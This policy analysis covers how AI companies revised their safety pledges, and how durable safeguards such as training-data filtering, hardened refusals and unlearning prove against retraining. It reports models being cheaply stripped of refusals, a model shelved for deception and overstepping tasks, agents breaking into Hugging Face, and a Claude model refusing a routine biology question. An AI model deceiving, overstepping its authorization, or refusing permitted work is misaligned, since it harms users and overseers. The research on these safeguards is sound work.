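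Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions because of other developers' behaviour only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help defend against. Ordinary competition did not count. Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not relax a model's safety level on the grounds that other companies' language models were also dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

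Anthropic reversed this position in October 2024, in another footnote in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company reasoned that if another frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic's own models would add little to the danger, and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

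In the same version, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its ASL-2 models against distillation, on the grounds that the models did not yet have dangerous abilities. Sixteen months later, it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. But in 2024 Anthropic thought copying was not yet a safety problem, so it does not seem to have dropped the commitment because of copies.

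Companies have also changed some pledges without citing competitors. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It said that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. Given the timing, the company may also have been fitting the standard to what it could achieve.

The largest change came in February with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic divided its safeguards into two lists, one that it planned to maintain whatever other companies did and a more ambitious one that it recommended to the whole industry. It kept its ASL-3 protections, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation.

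*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, explains how Anthropic changed its safety policy. The old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also stopped describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which had implied that it would pause if necessary.

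Version 3.0 of the policy also left out cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been assessing as a possible category of risk. Two months later the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability, even though it had not pledged to do so.

Revisions since then have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July the company stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted reports, and instead set a minimum of 200 employees.

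### What triggers Anthropic's conditional commitments

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has an appendix of conditional commitments, which bind the company or not depending on what its competitors do. The two strongest apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

A model crosses that threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In its example, more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, so two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

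Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed if a dramatic speedup in research from AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Its models could therefore do much of its research without triggering the two strongest commitments.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
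| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has "strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and that it could add it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

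Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely situation. If five competitors were close behind and each independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only 33%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

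A follower could make this problem worse. The policy does not define "soon", and the best open-weight models in 2026 were mostly two to seven months behind the leading models. If Anthropic expected a follower with weak safeguards to automate AI research within that time, it could decide that neither promise to delay applied. But followers might take much longer to automate AI research than to match general test scores.

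Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but this wording leaves the decision to the company. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to a high industry-wide risk, it has to publish an analysis of its competitors and describe its efforts to get regulators to act. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

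### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies have made their promises depend on what competitors do. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it could adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay "more protective" than the other developer's.

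That last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has released an open-weight model, because almost any safeguard at OpenAI would be more protective than one that users can remove. The condition on overall risk is stricter, because attackers who prefer OpenAI's product, or combine it with the open-weight model, could do more harm if OpenAI weakened its safeguard.

Google DeepMind included a looser clause in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on whether" other organizations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others had to act, or what evidence it would need before deciding not to adopt the measures itself.

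Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 assigned a model the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified. If a free model from another company already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own did not do so uniquely. Meta's clause is the easiest of these clauses for a cheap copy to trigger, and an independently developed model with the same capability would have the same effect as a direct copy.

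### Equal rivals or cheap copies

Anthropic gave three reasons for the February 2026 rewrite in an accompanying announcement. It said that tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which weakened the public case for action. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it might need later were very hard for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which called the strictest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic did not mention cheap copies or open-weight models in the announcement.

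An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The executive was probably thinking of companies such as OpenAI and Google, rather than those that trail by several months. The head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns about slowing down alone.

The timing doesn't suggest that cheap copies caused these changes either. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1 and showed how close a cheap follower could get to the leading models. By Epoch AI's measure, the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier grew from three months to four in early 2026, around the time Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause.

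Competition had not yet forced Anthropic to choose between its safeguards and its competitive position. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy described careless developers taking over while careful ones paused, but added that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic had also adopted its ASL-3 safeguards alone, at what it called a reasonable cost. So it weakened its promises about future models because it expected them to be too burdensome, while keeping the protections it already had.

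Chinese followers may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic blamed part of its difficulty on governments' growing concern with competitiveness, which is partly caused by Chinese developers' progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But his worry there is about China taking the lead, not about people using a cheaper model to get around Anthropic's filters.

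AI companies have weakened their safety pledges mainly because of competition from equal rivals, the lack of regulation and the difficulty of putting the strongest safeguards in place. Premise 5 was right that a leading company would weaken its pledge, but there is little evidence that cheap copies were the reason.

### Arguments over conditional promises

Slowing down alone can put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development across the whole frontier.

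Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company then gains more by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off slowing down together than racing each other. With a reliable agreement that each will slow down if the other does, they can choose between gaining 3 each and gaining 1 each.

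An agreement not to race only works if the companies can check on each other. Otherwise, each has reason to suspect that the others are racing in secret. The agreement also has to include every company that could take the lead. Two careful American laboratories might not be enough if a third company is just as close to the lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, gave a detailed defence of it, which Williams and Freund summarize. He stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and said that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

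Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, but they thought the promise was useful because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They also thought an actual pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable and explains why it is releasing the model anyway.

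They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. They argued that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it. They still came to view the rewrite more favourably than at first, because they preferred an honest policy to promises the company would not keep. The new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

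Other critics were harsher. On 18 November 2026, signatories of a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that they objected to Anthropic warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers cited its decision to drop the unilateral promise to pause. The organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do.

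Amodei believes a leading company can improve its rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that staying in front also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

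Some evidence supports Amodei's mechanism. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of the first RSP, and Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026. But many of them had also promised governments that they would write such frameworks, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain why they did. Companies can also copy a retreat. Williams and Freund worried that others would use version 3.0 of the RSP as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its new reporting.

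### Delays in 2026

Leading companies have held back models despite competition. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI had also paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios.

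OpenAI showed real restraint in these decisions, since it gave up some time despite having strong rivals. The decisions are weaker evidence that it would keep a pledge for the public's sake if doing so hurt its business, because it had commercial reasons to act even without a pledge. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and an agent that breaks into other companies' systems can bring lawsuits.

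Anthropic's delay had no such obvious trigger. On 30 November Amodei said the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security work by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

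The delay probably gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic would continue its other research during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, added that the estimate was probably slightly too low.

Anthropic has made a pledge that sounds smaller but may have more effect. It will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimated that if the company did this throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

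Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

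In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. But if the forecasts are right, Anthropic also lost very little of its lead through the six-week delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see this much restraint as a disaster. No one has yet tested the commercial cost of a delay long enough to matter.

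Voluntary delays are also hard for rivals to rely on, because a company that decides case by case when to slow down gives them no reason to expect that it will do so again. After Anthropic announced an earlier set of temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

Anthropic has met some of its own non-binding goals. It had planned to build an automated system by January 2027 that could find ways past its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outside testers. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it finished this work in October. However, the company judged its own success, and better testing does not slow competition between AI companies.

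### The Chinese developers' own pledges

Some followers have made pledges too. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The signatories promised to define intolerable risks and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, but none of the three Chinese companies did so in time.

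In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about their safety work. These promises resemble those of Western companies, but outsiders have little information to check whether the signatories keep them.

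Z.ai has made improvements, but its record is mixed. It took more care over safeguards with GLM-5.3 than with GLM-5.2, though GLM-5.3's protections were easy to get past. It also worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework for open-weight models, but well after the Paris deadline.

Z.ai was making more promises as its model gained on the leaders' in hacking ability, while Anthropic was weakening some of its own promises. Z.ai may have been responding to the greater danger of its model, to pressure from Chinese regulators, or to customers who wanted a more trustworthy product. A follower can strengthen its safeguards as it catches up. But a two-week delay, like the one before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, gives defenders little time.

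### What happened to a code without sanctions

The chemical industry has a longer record with voluntary promises. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies feared public anger and stricter laws. In 1989 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code that required members to follow common principles on safety and pollution. During the years researchers later studied, the code had no explicit penalties for members that ignored it.

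King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code worked. They compared the toxic emissions reported by members and other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for plant size and the kinds of chemicals they made. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

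The result fits the idea that some companies joined Responsible Care for the reputation. A company could share the credit for the program without paying to cut its emissions, because the public could not easily tell careful members from careless ones. The study shows that signing the code was a poor sign that a company would improve faster. It doesn't show that joining made companies worse, since members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers could not measure.

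The comparison best fits the robot makers' letter and shared AI codes, such as the Seoul commitments and the Chinese alliance's promises, because a careless signatory can benefit from the others' reputation. With an individual policy such as Anthropic's, critics can blame one company for changing it, as they did in 2026. But the criticism did not make Anthropic restore its promise to pause, and under version 3.4 of the policy the company still judges whether the conditions for a delay apply.

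## Safeguards built into products

A safeguard built into a product can outlast the pledge behind it, because a company can rewrite its pledge, as Anthropic did, but can't change a product that has left its control. How long the safeguard lasts depends on whether someone downloads the product or buys it second-hand, whether its owner alters it, and whether a competitor builds a substitute. The table shows which safeguards survive each event.

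| Safeguard | Survives download or resale? | Survives alteration by the owner? | Carries over to a competitor's substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider's filters and account checks | No | No | No, but a copier gets fewer answers |
| Trained refusals | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Refusals hardened against retraining | Yes | Only against weak attempts | No |
| Unlearning (training a finished model to forget) | Yes | Barely | No |
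| Unlearning, then distillation into a fresh model | Yes | Partly, in small tests | No |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Yes | Partly | No |
| Software lock on a drone or robot | Usually | Not against a skilled owner | No |
| Physical limit on range or payload | Yes | Partly | No |
| No place to mount a weapon | Yes | No | No |

Competitors can choose whether to add any of these safeguards to their own products. The safeguards differ much more in how hard they are for an owner to remove.

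### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, from an enormous amount of text. If the developer first removes papers on making viruses more dangerous from that text, the model doesn't learn what they contain. Someone who later strips out the model's refusals can get it to respond to questions about those methods, but its responses will lack the information in the papers.

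For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The first stage of the filter searched each document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology and passed those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. In the second stage, a small AI model checked whether the rest were actually about dangerous biology. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing used for training. To be cautious, the researchers skipped the second stage for most of the training and removed every document flagged by the first, about 8% of the total.

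The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Such tests are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a separate test in which their models rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

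The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best protections added after pretraining could withstand. The University of Oxford (2025) described this as training on up to 25,000 papers on topics such as virology and bioweapons.

Further training can cheaply restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that one such run would cost about $50 and reversing the safeguard less than $100. The attacker would also need a suitable collection of papers and the skill to run the training. If the cost grew in proportion to the model's size, restoring the knowledge to a model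 100 times larger would cost between $5,000 and $10,000, which would deter many amateurs but no government.

A filtered model can also use dangerous text that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the summary of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. An AI agent with a search tool might find such a paper by itself, though the user could probably have found it too. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made the models fail the questions even when the supplied text contained the answers. But none of the protections worked when someone both retrained the model and gave it the text.

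### Filtering experiments in 2026

Four later experiments used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*, with 8 million to 5 billion parameters, but compared many sizes. All four found that filtering removes more of the unwanted ability, or is harder to undo, in larger models.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, because their models were too small to do anything dangerous enough to measure. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. After the same refusal training, the model filtered by word and phrase refused medical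 questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the removed documents as well as filtering them out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, an ordinary step changes the weights *θ* to

*θ* − *η*∇*ℓ*(kept text),

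where *ℓ* is the model's prediction error, ∇*ℓ* is the direction in which that error rises fastest and *η* is the size of the step. The added step changes them to

*θ* + *cη*∇*ℓ*(removed text),

where *c* sets how strongly the training pushes the other way. With about one billion parameters, a model trained like this needed 20 times as much retraining as a merely filtered one before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. But that was still only two million tokens, or about 0.01% of the original training. When the researchers kept going, its advantage over word-by-word filtering on medical questions disappeared.

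Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data that left out viral proteins. These models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good with others. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences cost $47 to $79. Larger models needed retraining on a greater share of their original training data to undo the filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that the share shrank as models grew. So it's unclear how much retraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need.

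A developer may not want to lose the knowledge entirely, since vaccine researchers need much of it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a removable module for each sensitive subject. Text about viruses always updated the virus module but changed the rest of the model only some of the time, so much of what the model learned about viruses stayed in the module. A developer could give vetted biologists the complete model and publish a version without the module. One training run replaced the five needed for separately filtered models, with similar results at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. To test the removal, the researchers retrained the model on only about half a million tokens, and they expect more retraining to restore some of the ability.

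Filtering training data, like a provider's filters, probably helps more against biological weapons than against hacking. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, points out that much of biology rests on particular experimental findings, which a model has to get from text. Hacking ability is harder to leave out, because developers will not remove general programming skill from products they sell to programmers. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity papers in their study, but they measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into a computer.

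### Hardening a finished model

Training data must be filtered before training, so filtering can't protect an existing model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to do that. In one version, the developer repeatedly imitates an attacker who retrains the model to comply with harmful requests, then adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive. If this works, removing the refusals would take something close to training a new model.

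The inventors of such methods have often reported that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. Other researchers have usually broken them within several hundred steps, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Inventors typically try a few attacks with fixed settings, while a real attacker can keep changing the settings until an attack works.

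Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for the best settings for each of nine kinds of attack. They tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Every model, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack against it.

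Hardening can also damage a model. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison partly because earlier testers had found that it made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. On present evidence, hardened refusals may delay a careless attacker, but a developer shouldn't rely on them to justify releasing a dangerous model.

### Unlearning and a fresh start

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching the model to withhold it. The developer might train the model to be uncertain about a chosen subject, or scramble how it processes that subject internally. The model then does badly on tests of the subject. But Tse and colleagues report that these techniques tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that even the best recent ones have failed after very little further training, some of it unrelated to the subject.

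Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why good test results can mislead. They trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it further until its outputs almost exactly matched those of a model that had never seen Korean. When they taught both models Korean, the one that had known it before learned much faster, so traces of the language must have remained in its weights.

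The researchers then trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the one that had never seen Korean. It learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. They got similar results when the teacher had known Korean and then unlearned it. This second student copied its teacher's behaviour but not the hidden traces of Korean, because it never had the teacher's weights.

Training a fresh student costs nearly as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version. They partly overwrote the unlearned model's weights with random noise, giving new weights of

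(1 − *α*) × old weights + *αβ* × noise,

where *α* sets how much of the old model to replace and *β* sets the strength of the noise. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. A higher *α* destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, this version was as hard to reverse as perfect filtering and took 60% to 80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch. Someone had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

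The language tests used models of only 100 million parameters, and results varied with the unlearning method. After one method, an arithmetic model answered 62% of addition and subtraction problems correctly, compared with 80% after another. Distillation still made the first method's forgetting much more durable, but the result was less impressive than with the other methods. At best, this approach can match filtering. If *Deep Ignorance* is a guide, someone with a suitable collection of papers could still undo the forgetting fairly cheaply, or supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

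### What a copier cannot collect

While a model stays private, its provider's filters limit what others can collect from its outputs to train copies. Some people get past the filters, so a private model that never learned the blocked material is safer still.

But before followers train their models on a leader's answers, they train them on web pages, books and scientific papers, which hold much of the same knowledge. Withholding answers should slow followers most when the leader's model has worked out something nobody has written down, such as why a particular experiment keeps failing.

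A leading AI maker's refusal may withhold little if its competitors' models answer the same question. In a small test described in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the researcher's blog bede.im, a molecular biologist asked several models to explain a routine method for breaking open human cells in a patient's sample so that laboratories can study the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote reports that the biologist graded at 85%, ten points above the older Claude Opus 5's. V4-Pro's report cost five cents.

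This test used one harmless question and one judge. The models could also search for papers, so their answers may have depended as much on the search tool as on training. That distinction makes little difference to an attacker. If the information is in published papers, a follower's model can get it without Claude.

### Software locks and physical limits

A software lock on a drone or robot, such as DJI's geofencing, stays in place when the owner sells the machine, but a skilled owner can change the software. The maker can also remove the lock with an update, as DJI did. An update cannot remove physical limits, such as the power of a drone's motors.

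Physical limits are also harder for the owner to change, because the parts depend on one another. Suppose a drone's battery makes up 30% of its weight. Doubling the battery doubles the stored energy but makes the drone 30% heavier. The power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so the drone needs 48% more power and stays in the air about 35% longer. A much longer flight would require larger rotors and motors, so the owner would in effect be building a different drone.

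A low payload limit would also restrict honest customers. A rifle weighs only three or four kilograms, and Unitree's small Go2 has carried one in a Chinese military video. A robot too weak for a rifle would also be too weak for many sensors and tools. Small camera drones can already drop grenades, and a limit low enough to prevent that might also prevent them from carrying a better camera. Physical limits work best when the dangerous use needs much more range or strength than the ordinary one.

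Leaving out a weapon mount is the weakest of these measures, because anyone with a drill or a strap can still attach a weapon, as US Marines and hobbyists have done. The omission may still matter legally, because it shows that the maker did not design the robot as a weapon.

Filtering training data is the nearest AI equivalent of fitting a weak motor, because the model never gains the ability, while trained refusals are more like a software lock. But someone who strengthens a robot has to buy parts and repeat the work for each one, whereas an altered AI model is a file that one skilled person can share with everybody. A physical limit therefore prevents most of the harm if it stops 99% of owners, but an AI safeguard that stops the same share of users may prevent very little if the rest publish their altered models.

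Engineers have also proposed a hardware lock for AI models. The developer would encrypt the weights, and the processor would run them only with an authorized key. Tse and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that this works at the size of a frontier model. The lock would also remove much of the appeal of open weights, since users choose them partly to avoid asking the developer's permission.

### Cost and adoption

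Filtering training data is cheap enough for followers. O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs in a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 2,900 processor-hours. That would cost less than $12,000 at the $4 per processor-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. OpenAI spent 2.1 million processor-hours training its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, so even a filtering run 20 times as large would have added less than 3% to that total. O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi have all published their code, so a follower wouldn't need to invent a method.

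A follower may worry more about weakening its product. In the medical experiments, filtering made the model somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject that the researchers wanted to keep. A company that sells to laboratories could lose customers to a rival that doesn't filter. A small developer that builds on someone else's open-weight model can't filter that model's pretraining data.

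Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories use basic filtering of training data, and a few have released filtered open-weight models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, aimed especially at hazardous biological knowledge. Among specialist models, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and fungi, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. But outsiders can rarely check how well the filters worked. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers that mentioned filtering, and none gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had measured success.

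OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible, and in tests it still stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological and cyber risk. But on most biology tests, at least one open-weight model from another developer scored nearly as well without special retraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), which describes these tests, concluded that the release might add "a small amount" of new biological risk. OpenAI published no version of gpt-oss-120b trained on unfiltered data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the filter contributed.

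AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. For small biological models, that argument is much weaker now that restoring the missing ability costs about $80. Thinking Machines called curating training data "an active research question rather than an established solution". For its Inkling models, it relied instead on tests showing that Inkling without its refusals was no more dangerous than models anyone could already download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats data curation as an unsolved problem.

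There is less sign that Chinese followers have adopted filtering. In the framework they wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available. Z.ai's support for this advice is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that Z.ai filtered the data for its own GLM models. There is also little sign that any large developer has released a model with hardened refusals, or one made by unlearning followed by distillation.

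Filtering training data would do the most good in the few strongest open-weight models, because an attacker can ignore a filtered model if an equally capable unfiltered one is available. Nobody can recall the unfiltered models already in circulation, but they will fall behind newer ones. If Moonshot and Z.ai filtered dangerous biology papers out of the training data for their next flagships, an attacker interested in biology would have to choose between an older model trained on those papers and a better one trained without them, or find the papers and add them to the better model.

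## Laws, screening and defences that do not depend on a pledge

A law can require the same safeguard from every seller, pledged or not, as the US Remote ID rule does for drones. But governments have to be able to enforce it, which is hard when people can copy a model's weights across borders like any other file. Other measures avoid this problem by controlling something an attacker needs besides the model, such as synthetic DNA, or by fixing the software attackers would break into.

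### Laws in force in Europe and three American states

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Giving the model away in the course of business counts as putting it on the market. The Act spares most open-source developers much of the paperwork, but not those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model for its abilities or number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

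These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act let the Commission start enforcing them a year later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a developer withdraw a model, but that does not remove copies people have already downloaded. Alibaba has a reason to comply because it has European customers, but a developer with no staff or revenue in Europe could ignore a fine.

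Some developers exclude Europe in their licences, as Meta did for its Llama 4 models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that builds such a model into a product for Europeans then takes on the developer's duties. The rule is a sensible way to deal with foreign downloads, because the business has an address or customers in Europe, but it does nothing about a criminal who runs the model at home. Under the same guidelines, someone who retrains a model normally counts as its developer only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes far less, so someone who does only that would not normally count.

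California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A company that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but the company still chooses most of what it promises, and it can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

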